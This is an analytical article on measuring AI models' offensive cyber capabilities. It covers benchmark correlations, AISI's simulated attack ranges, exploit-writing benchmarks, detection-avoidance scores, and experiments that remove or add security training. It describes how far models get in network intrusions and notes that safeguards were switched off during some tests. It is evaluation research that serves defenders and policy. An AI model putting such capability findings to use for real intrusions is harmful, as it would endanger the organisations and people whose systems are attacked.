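The comparison is weaker for the newest models because software tests are also running out of hard tasks. METR warned in January that its revised suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes METR's newest tests of public models, reported that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

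### One factor behind many benchmarks

Researchers use horizons to compare whole fields, and correlations between benchmarks to find out whether models that score well in one field also score well in another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for those from different categories. Each pair had at least five models in common, which is a very small minimum.

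Epoch AI also compared the benchmarks with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several of them. The median correlation between the index and a benchmark was 0.90, and the range was 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are partly circular, since the benchmarks feed into the index. Epoch AI's categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the figures don't show how closely security scores correlate with scores on the other benchmarks. A correlation between cyber scores and the ECI across many models would be much more direct evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

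Even a very high correlation would fit both explanations. Suppose coding and hacking are completely separate skills, but laboratories work on both, so each score rises by one point a year. Each score also varies randomly and independently around that trend, with a standard deviation of half a point. The correlation between the two scores will be about 0.94 among models released evenly over seven years, but about 0.08 among models released within the same six months. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

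Comparing models of similar age removes much of the problem, but not all of it. A laboratory with more money and better engineers may train its models harder on both coding and security. Its models would then lead on both even if training in one did not improve the other.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes these possibilities as two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all.

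The analysis behind this article used principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. A second, much weaker component gave positive weight to tests in which models act as agents and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The author took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not also become exceptional at mathematics.

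The second component matters for hacking because breaking into a system is also agentic work. A Claude model might hack better than its general score predicts because it is good at using tools and keeping to a plan, which would help it equally with ordinary software tasks. This is another reason to compare hacking scores with scores on other agentic tasks as well as with a general index.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) helps make this possible by replacing the single scale with four, including one for agentic capabilities. However, more scales are harder to estimate. Four of the ten runs of the analysis converged on a second solution, which placed human ability levels slightly differently.

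This kind of analysis can find a separate hacking ability only if the data include enough hacking tests. None of the twelve most heavily weighted benchmarks in Epoch AI's first component is a security test. The *ADELE technical blog* criticizes such studies more broadly for using benchmark sets too narrow to represent the full range of cognitive tasks. It also argues that a model with only one to three underlying abilities should not have the uneven strengths observed. The Epoch AI article suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not been trained for and checking whether the scores still follow general capability. This is difficult for outsiders because they don't know what the training data contained.

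### Mythos Preview and the earlier trend

Since a high correlation fits both explanations, models that depart from the pattern may be more informative. The best-known candidate is Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, built much like the general index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of one to five.

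People disagreed about how far ahead Mythos Preview was partly because they were discussing different versions of it. Some tests used an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting bugs. Later tests used the much stronger version that Anthropic had given to its partners in April. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the first benchmarks, so a real difference could hardly show. Much of the measured jump came from newer and harder tests such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

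The index mostly measures exploit development, so its jump doesn't show that models improved as much at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought earlier models were already good at this, and that much of the recent rise in reported vulnerabilities could come from higher spending on searching for them. Epoch AI also had to combine scores from different sources and testing rules. Some benchmarks count only the first attempt, while others give credit if any of eight, twelve or sixteen attempts succeeds.

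General capability may have jumped at the same time, since Anthropic's models seem to have improved faster overall during this period. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's AECI, an index of benchmark results, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the faster pace began in October and held steady, the six months to April 2026 brought more than eleven months of progress at the old rate, which would put Anthropic's models about five months ahead of the old general trend. That is well within Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview's lead in hacking.

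This calculation is rough because METR's estimate is uncertain, the two trends cover different sets of models, and Anthropic's index may include hacking tests. But it shows that a general speed-up could account for most of the lead. AISI's calculation from METR's software results gives weaker support for the same explanation. Including Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time from 4.2 months to 4, so the model was probably ahead of the software trend as well.

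The two versions of Mythos Preview could be a better test. They belong to the same model family and came out close together, but the later one was clearly better at hacking. If its scores in coding and mathematics had barely changed, training aimed at security would be the most likely explanation. If those scores had risen by a similar amount, cyber-specific skill would explain little of the improvement.

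It's also unclear whether Mythos Preview is good at every kind of hacking. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, in tests by the security company XBOW, the model was excellent at finding vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them. This is nearly the opposite of Epoch AI's finding. The results may conflict because the targets differ. ExploitBench and much of ExploitGym involve low-level flaws in a browser engine or an operating system, while XBOW concentrates on web applications.

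### Cheaper models

If hacking depended on special training at two or three leading laboratories, cheaper models from other developers should be much further behind in hacking than in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on 70 narrow hacking tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025, the gap in hacking between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months.

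A gap this short suggests that whatever produces hacking ability spreads quickly. Programming ability and the methods for training models on security tasks may both spread just as fast. AISI tested only hacking, so its results don't show whether these models were equally far behind in other fields.

XBOW's account of mid-tier models gives more support to the general-capability explanation. According to Albert Ziegler, its head of AI, an open-source model given a long and complex task in early 2026 "would just get lost". By August, mid-tier models could mostly manage moderately complex agentic tasks. Because they are cheap, users can let them run for longer, and they sometimes overtake a frontier model as a result. Staying on course is useful far beyond security, but XBOW did not test whether the same models had improved as much at long tasks in other fields.

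Models may also rank differently when compared at equal cost rather than at equal numbers of tokens, without any change in their skill. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models always solved. For the price of one Opus 4.5 run, a user could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro more than forty times.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network. It scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when new. So a model can match Opus 4.5 on narrow hacking tasks and still fall well short of it on a task that connects many steps. Either weak long-term planning or the lack of a hacking technique needed at one particular step would explain this. AISI notes that how far each model got does not show which of these stopped it.

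## Where models succeed and fail in simulated attacks

When an agent fails partway through a simulated attack, the step where it stopped can be more informative than its total score. If several otherwise different models stop at the same step, they probably lack some knowledge that the step requires. If they stop at different steps, and get further when allowed to work longer, the problem is more likely to be poor planning or too little time. Much of the public data on where models stop comes from AISI's cyber ranges.

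### A company network and a cooling tower

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate zones. The full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, up from its first estimate of 14. A second range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, the equipment and software that run physical machinery. In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, and the designers have planted the vulnerabilities it needs. Nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off security alerts.

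AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, averaged 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

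The step count overstates how close that best run came to finishing. The run completed 69% of the steps, but AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours. That averages roughly 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. A model could therefore stall late in the attack simply because the later steps take longer, even if it isn't missing any particular piece of knowledge.

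AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI found that Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, so the failure doesn't show whether it knew enough about industrial equipment. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which AISI took as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5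 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Later evidence also suggests that the need for industrial knowledge is a weak barrier. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated industrial laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, despite being unfamiliar with the systems. In one case, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

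### What more computation adds

AISI and the security company Irregular each gave models far more inference compute than usual on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Many older models gained little from extra tokens because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual amount.

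Better memory and planning are general abilities, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* found similar gains outside hacking. Raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Raising it to five million improved performance on mathematics and academic questions by about 22%. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, which fits the same pattern.

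The gains did not extend to HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. Every model stopped improving there within its usual limit. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, the results support the easy-checking explanation at least as well as the general one, because answering health questions also takes general ability, but a model can't test whether its answer is right. AISI also noted that METR's results suggested the gains might not continue for every kind of task, even in software.

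An agent that doesn't know how a piece of software behaves can often find out by experimenting, which uses tokens. A gain from extra computation therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge it needed. Knowledge and computation are partly substitutes, so a specialist model might reach the same step with a much smaller token budget.

The number of tokens a task requires could also measure its difficulty. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. In both fields, the number rose with the time a skilled human would take. If the same models needed far fewer tokens for a six-hour hacking task than for a six-hour programming task, that would suggest either that the hacking task was easier than it looked or that the models had extra skill at it. Equal token counts would be evidence against both explanations.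 AISI's results cannot settle this on their own, because different sets of models attempted the two groups of tasks, and newer models often solve the same task with fewer tokens.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. This suggests that a single general ability doesn't fully explain the results, because if it did, the stronger model should have at least as good a chance on every task. Some of these reversals must be luck, but a share as high as 30% would be surprising if luck were the only cause. But the collections cover several fields, so this is not evidence about hacking in particular.

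### A network with no planted way in

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and that nobody deliberately left a way in. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no account on it, and must gain administrative control of the research systems.

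Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

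GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy even though it had consistently taken over one of AISI's earlier simulated networks, so something that mattered little on the earlier network was decisive on this one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This work drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols, as well as what sounds like general research ability, so the successes alone cannot show which of these GPT-5.6 Sol lacked.

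Some conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real company's network. Zorz reports that AISI switched off the models' safeguards and a built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. However, the network was small and had none of the neglected old systems that often make real companies easy to attack. AISI also thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

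A defender can make an attack much harder without changing any of its steps. The agent described earlier, with a 5% chance of success on each of fifty attempts, succeeds about 92% of the time when there is no defender. If each failure also has a 10% chance of alerting a defender who locks the agent out for good, that falls to about 34%. Retrying helps much less against a defender, so ranges without defenders probably favour models whose main strength is persistence.

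Planted flaws also make a task easier because they guarantee that an attack is possible, and the designers usually have some idea of how an attacker would find them. Without planted flaws, a model may fail only because there was nothing to find. Zero Energy clearly had a way in, but its difficulty is hard to compare with that of other tasks. The twelve successes were also all against the same network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into this network reliably, but they are much weaker evidence of how many other well-secured networks it could enter.

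### From a known flaw to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* tests only one part of an attack, which is turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Its 898 tasks are based on real vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the browser engine V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the patch. It has two hours to run code it should not be able to run and retrieve a hidden flag. A second AI agent checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw, since the first might have reached the flag through a different, easier one.

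| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

These results are for runs with standard defences switched off. Switching them on reduced success rates substantially, though not to zero.

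The results by type of software are more informative than the totals. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ordinary programs and on V8, but GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many kernel tasks. Assuming the tasks are independent, the reversal between ordinary programs and the kernel is about 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A single ability, even one specific to hacking, would not produce this reversal. GPT-5.5 may know more about the Linux kernel.

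Time is another possible explanation. Mythos Preview spent an average of 102 of the 120 minutes allowed on each task, while GPT-5.5 spent 70, so the limit probably cut off many of Mythos Preview's attempts. If kernel tasks take longer, it could have lost more of them this way. The two models also ran in different agent programs. Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average, so its low score may reflect stopping early more than its ability to write exploits.

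Some of the tasks are probably impossible. Automated tools found many of the flaws by searching for inputs that crash a program, and a crash does not always let an attacker run code. The benchmark's designers did not remove the flaws that can't be exploited this way. They told Epoch AI that they thought 60% to 70% of the tasks were achievable with the defences off. At the midpoint of that range, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the achievable tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks.

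GPT-6 Astra later scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That is about two thirds of the achievable tasks if OpenAI ran the test under similar conditions. The article also reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have done better on the original partly because it already knew about the older flaws or how people had exploited them, but the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit.

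### Isolated skills, long scenarios and real systems

Irregular has three collections of tests, which allow a comparison of the same two models on short and long tasks. Its Atomic Challenges each test a narrow skill. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the agent must plan and carry out a whole attack. FrontierCyber uses current, real systems, such as phones, databases and browsers, with no planted flaws. The scores below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

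| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at most of the isolated skills but failed nearly three quarters of the long scenarios. Combining the skills was evidently harder than using them separately, and GPT-6 Astra improved most on tasks that required combining them. On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The improvement in log-odds was about 1.4 on CyScenarioBench and 1.2 on FrontierCyber. Similar gains on two very different kinds of test are what we would expect if one broad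 ability had improved, though that ability could still be specific to hacking.

Avoiding detection is the exception. Its score barely changed from 51%, whereas an improvement of 1.3 logits would have raised it to about 79%. The skill may require specialist knowledge that GPT-6 Astra's training did not improve, and it may be harder to practise because attackers often don't find out whether anyone noticed them. However, the flat score may depend on very few tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once and had perfect scores in the other two skills, so both unsolved challenges must have tested avoiding detection. If only four or five challenges tested this skill, those two alone could have kept the average near 50%.

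Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that nobody knows in advance how hard it is to break into a real system with no planted flaw. Irregular therefore estimates the difficulty of each challenge from features such as how closely others have examined the code, how strong the system's defences are and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then checks these estimates against what models achieve.

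The difficulty labels did not predict how well GPT-5.6 Sol would do. It did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Models may find different things hard than the experts who design the tests do, or some of the "Easy" systems may have had no flaw to find. Either way, solving a challenge that experts labelled Hard does not show that a model has unusual skill.

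Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The zeros on Elite challenges seem to reflect a real limit, but they may not rule out a success rate of a few per cent. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, there were at most about thirty Elite challenges, and a model with that success rate could easily solve none of them.

### Poor planning or missing knowledge?

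In late 2025, Irregular described models that usually wrote correct commands and suggested sensible next steps, but could not keep an accurate picture of the network or switch to another approach when one failed. They failed at long chains of steps even when they could do many of the steps individually. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests agents on several simulated networks, reported a similar weakness in the long series of steps that follow a break-in. Results also varied greatly from one run to the next. This is evidence that missing knowledge isn't the main problem, since a model that lacks an essential fact should fail in much the same place each time.

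Some failures in *AgentCyberRange* are harder to classify. Agents overlooked hidden parts of a system that they could have attacked, perhaps because they searched poorly or did not know where such parts usually are. They also left warning signs when defences were active. This fits the flat score for avoiding detection in Irregular's tests, and suggests that ranges without defenders do not test a part of hacking at which models are still weak.

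The best step-by-step evidence that a model failed because it lacked knowledge comes from the open-weight model GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, AISI found that it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A model that planned badly would probably have fallen behind sooner. But the agent has more to remember with every step, so weak planning could also show up suddenly. One way to test this would be to start a fresh copy of GLM-5.2 at step 12 with a short, accurate summary of everything found so far. If the fresh copy stalled in the same place, missing knowledge would be the better explanation, but if it got through, weak planning had probably stopped the original.

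## Experiments that change training, knowledge or tools

Developers improve coding, planning and security at the same time, so scores from finished models cannot show where hacking ability comes from. To isolate the effect of the security material, a developer could train two copies of the same model and leave that material out of one. If models have cyber-specific skill, that copy should fall behind the other much further in hacking than in coding.

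Researchers can also change what an agent knows while it works, for instance by giving it written instructions, or change the programming language it has to use. Such experiments are rare for the strongest models because training a second copy is expensive. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, published one in October 2026.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security material

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of preparing the open-weight model of that name. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as Moonshot increased post-training, the later part of training that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant or agent. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in its general mid-training data, which a model sees between its first broad training and the final stages, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning.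 It removed both before the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then ran both versions on its own internal test of exploit development. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The software's usual defences are switched on. The agent gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to run code of its own choosing. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

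The new model gained 57.2 percentage points over K3 with the security material and 47.7 points without it, so about 83% of the improvement remained. Log-odds are a better measure, because percentage points understate differences near the top of the scale, where few tasks are left to solve. K3 scored −0.69 logits, the released model (without the material) 1.45, and the unfiltered model 2.25. On this measure, the gain falls from 2.95 to 2.14 logits, so about 73% of it remains.

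It would be easy to conclude that three quarters of the improvement in hacking came from general capability. The experiment doesn't support that.

The test was probably tiny. Moonshot also reported a score of 85.7% for a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If there were 21 tasks, removing the security material lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be luck. A larger test might show that the removal had no effect or a much bigger one. The gain over K3 is more certain, because ten extra tasks out of 21 is too many to put down to chance.

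The removal was also incomplete. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security in its first broad training was still there. K3 had learned a good deal, as Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it solved several narrow challenges involving forged certificates, browser exploits, memory corruption and attacks across more than one machine. The filter also left in ordinary code, some of which teaches things that exploit writers need, such as how programs manage memory. Whether to call that knowledge general or cyber-specific depends on how much it helps with ordinary programming.

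K3 is also a poor baseline because it differs from K3.1 Pro in much more than security material. The newer model had far more post-training, with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. This might have raised general capability enough to explain the gain that remained after filtering, but Moonshot's coding results make that harder to believe. On the company's internal test of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%, or about 0.2 logits. Hacking improved by ten times as much in logits, even after the filtering.

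The two tests may not be comparable, since scores on one may rise faster with ability than scores on the other. The coding test may also include many tasks that are still too hard for either model. Even so, anyone who attributes the improvement in hacking to general coding ability needs to explain why the gap is this large.

K3 may have been unusually weak at hacking, in which case K3.1 Pro's jump was partly catching up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects K3's poor exploit scores to an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had trained it on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a method called distillation. If the accusation is true, K3 could have picked up a lot of general ability and much less hacking ability, because a commercial model's outputs would contain plenty of ordinary work and few working exploits.

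The most useful part of Moonshot's comparison is between the two versions of K3.1 Pro, which have the same base and, as far as Moonshot has described them, differ mainly in the security material. Measuring cyber-specific skill also requires knowing how the two versions compare on other work. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, so it evidently remained a strong programmer after the filtering. If the unfiltered version scored the same, the best estimate is that the removed material had added about 0.8 logits of cyber-specific skill. If the unfiltered version was also better at coding, some of that gain was in general ability.

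### Beam

Reflection, an American company, also tried to keep offensive cyber material out of an open-weight model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company curated Beam's training data to exclude exploit collections, malware source code and practical guidance on carrying out attacks. The company also trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests.

The exclusion may not have covered pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The report mentions filtering out duplicates, personal data and sexual content at that stage, and leaves filtering for particular kinds of harm to future models. Beam may therefore have been trained on a fair amount of text about hacking before the curation began.

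Reflection tested Beam on 50 of Irregular's private challenges, 40 short ones and 10 long attack scenarios. The model worked alone and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Beam | Other models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 solved | Most solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | About half solved | Roughly half to two thirds solved |
| Hard | 14 | Second-highest number solved | Between one and six solved |
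| Expert | 1 | Not solved | One model solved it |

Beam did better than every other Western open-weight model in the comparison but worse than the leading open-weight models overall. The two best models solved 31 of the 50. A model can evidently become fairly good at hacking even when its developer tries to keep attack material out. There was no unfiltered version of Beam to compare, so we don't know how much better it would have been without the filtering.

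Beam failed five easy challenges that most of the other models solved, yet it was among the best on the hard ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the filtering had removed knowledge of standard attacks, because the model would then do worse on routine exploits and better on challenges that require working something out. That would be a small piece of evidence that cyber-specific knowledge contributes to hacking success.

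Refusals could produce the same pattern. In Reflection's separate safety tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests about cyber attacks, compared with 67% for Kimi K3. A refusal during a hacking challenge counts as a failure, and an easy challenge may look more like a textbook attack than a hard one does. Reading the transcripts of the five failures would probably show whether they were refusals.

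### Models trained for security

Several companies have done the opposite and added security training. Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes how the lab built its XekRung model this way. The lab first generated large amounts of synthetic security data, then continued the model's pretraining, fine-tuned it on examples and finished with reinforcement learning.

Companies would have less reason to build specialised models if general capability were enough to produce hacking ability, but they may also build them for other reasons. A specialised model can be cheaper to run, and much of the demand comes from defenders, who need a model to sort through alerts and explain flaws as well as exploit them.

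Microsoft also has a security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, from the newsletter Data Points, calls it the company's answer to big security models. A specialised model that matched a large general one at hacking but was much worse at ordinary programming would be good evidence of cyber-specific skill.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues reported that Cyber-Zero, which trains models on reconstructed hacking sessions, raised success on capture-the-flag benchmarks by up to 13.1 percentage points compared with the same models before this training. But models also learn from these sessions how to issue commands, read the results and recover from mistakes, which would help an agent with almost any task. Measuring how much of the gain was cyber-specific would require training another copy on the same number of ordinary programming sessions and comparing the two.

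OpenAI's newest security model could allow a cleaner comparison between frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) describes the model as "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities" and to stay within the limits that researchers set. The company also calls it more capable at finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, identifies it as a version of GPT-6 Astra. Running both models on the same hacking and coding tasks would show roughly what the extra training added.

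That comparison would first have to account for refusals. Suppose a general model can solve 80% of the hacking tasks it attempts but refuses 30% of all tasks, so it scores 56%. Its developer then makes a security version that is identical except that it never refuses, and it scores 80%. The difference is about 1.1 logits, which is more than Moonshot's filtering removed, even though the security version has no additional knowledge.

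The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5.4-Cyber. The best way to address it is to test both models with refusals turned off. Excluding refused tasks from the score is simpler but less reliable, because a model may refuse exactly the tasks it would have failed.

### What developers say about their own training

Developers know what they trained their models on, so their statements should settle part of the dispute. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for its hacking abilities, and attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is the clearest statement of the general-capability explanation from a company whose model is central to the dispute.

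A model that wasn't "explicitly" trained to hack may still have been trained on security tasks. Maier writes that nobody trained K3.1 Pro to hack on purpose, but also that Moonshot's reinforcement learning included security tasks. These can both be true, because a company that trains a model on hundreds of fields may include security without setting out to build a hacker. The model will still get better at hacking in particular. Anthropic's statement doesn't rule this out for Mythos Preview, and it would be more informative if it gave the share of security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning.

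Brumley reports supplying thousands of hacking environments each month, so there is evidently a market for such tasks. He doesn't say which models were trained on them, and a company might use some of them only for testing. But with sales on that scale, it would be surprising if every leading model had learned to hack purely as a by-product of learning to program.

Companies also have an interest in how their training is described. A company selling to security teams gains by presenting its model as a trained specialist, while one worried about regulators may prefer to say that the ability emerged by itself. Moonshot's statement is more credible than most because it included a measurement, and a somewhat embarrassing one. After deliberate cuts, the model the company was releasing still solved 81% of its exploit tasks.

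### Giving an agent written procedures

Documents can also give an agent security knowledge without further training. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that tested this approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent attempted 15 capture-the-flag challenges in memory corruption, reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. It tried each challenge three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 180 runs. Only the documents differed between conditions. The agent always had the same tools, including a network scanner and programs for taking software apart.

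| Documents given to the agent | Lines | Solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 55 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) | 20.1 minutes |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 1,478 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) | 19.1 minutes |
| Attack templates and a step-by-step method | 1,976 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) | 18.5 minutes |
| All of these, with guides to using them | 4,147 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) | 17.1 minutes |

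The agent did slightly better with every addition, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The full set of documents added 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.8 to +24.6, so the documents may have done some harm or helped a great deal.

With 45 runs per condition, an experiment has only about a one in five chance of detecting a true improvement from 77.8% to 86.7%, so a null result is little evidence against an improvement of that size. A four in five chance would require roughly 285 runs per condition. Even that estimate is optimistic, because three attempts at the same challenge provide less information than attempts at three different ones.

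Another problem is that the agent started out solving 77.8% of its tasks, so it could improve by at most 22.2 points. Chacko and colleagues compare their result with SkillsBench, a benchmark on which written procedures added an average of 16.2 points across eleven fields, with gains of 4.5 points in software engineering and 51.9 in healthcare. A gain as large as the one in healthcare was impossible here. The measured improvement is about 0.6 logits, which would take an agent from 50% to 65% on a harder set of tasks. Few people would call that negligible if a larger study confirmed it.

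The documents also seem to have misled the agent at least once. On a task that required measuring how long a program took to respond, it failed all three times without documents, succeeded twice with the attack templates and succeeded once with all the documents. The recorded lessons had apparently pushed it towards a technique that did not suit the problem, though three attempts per condition are far too few to prove this.

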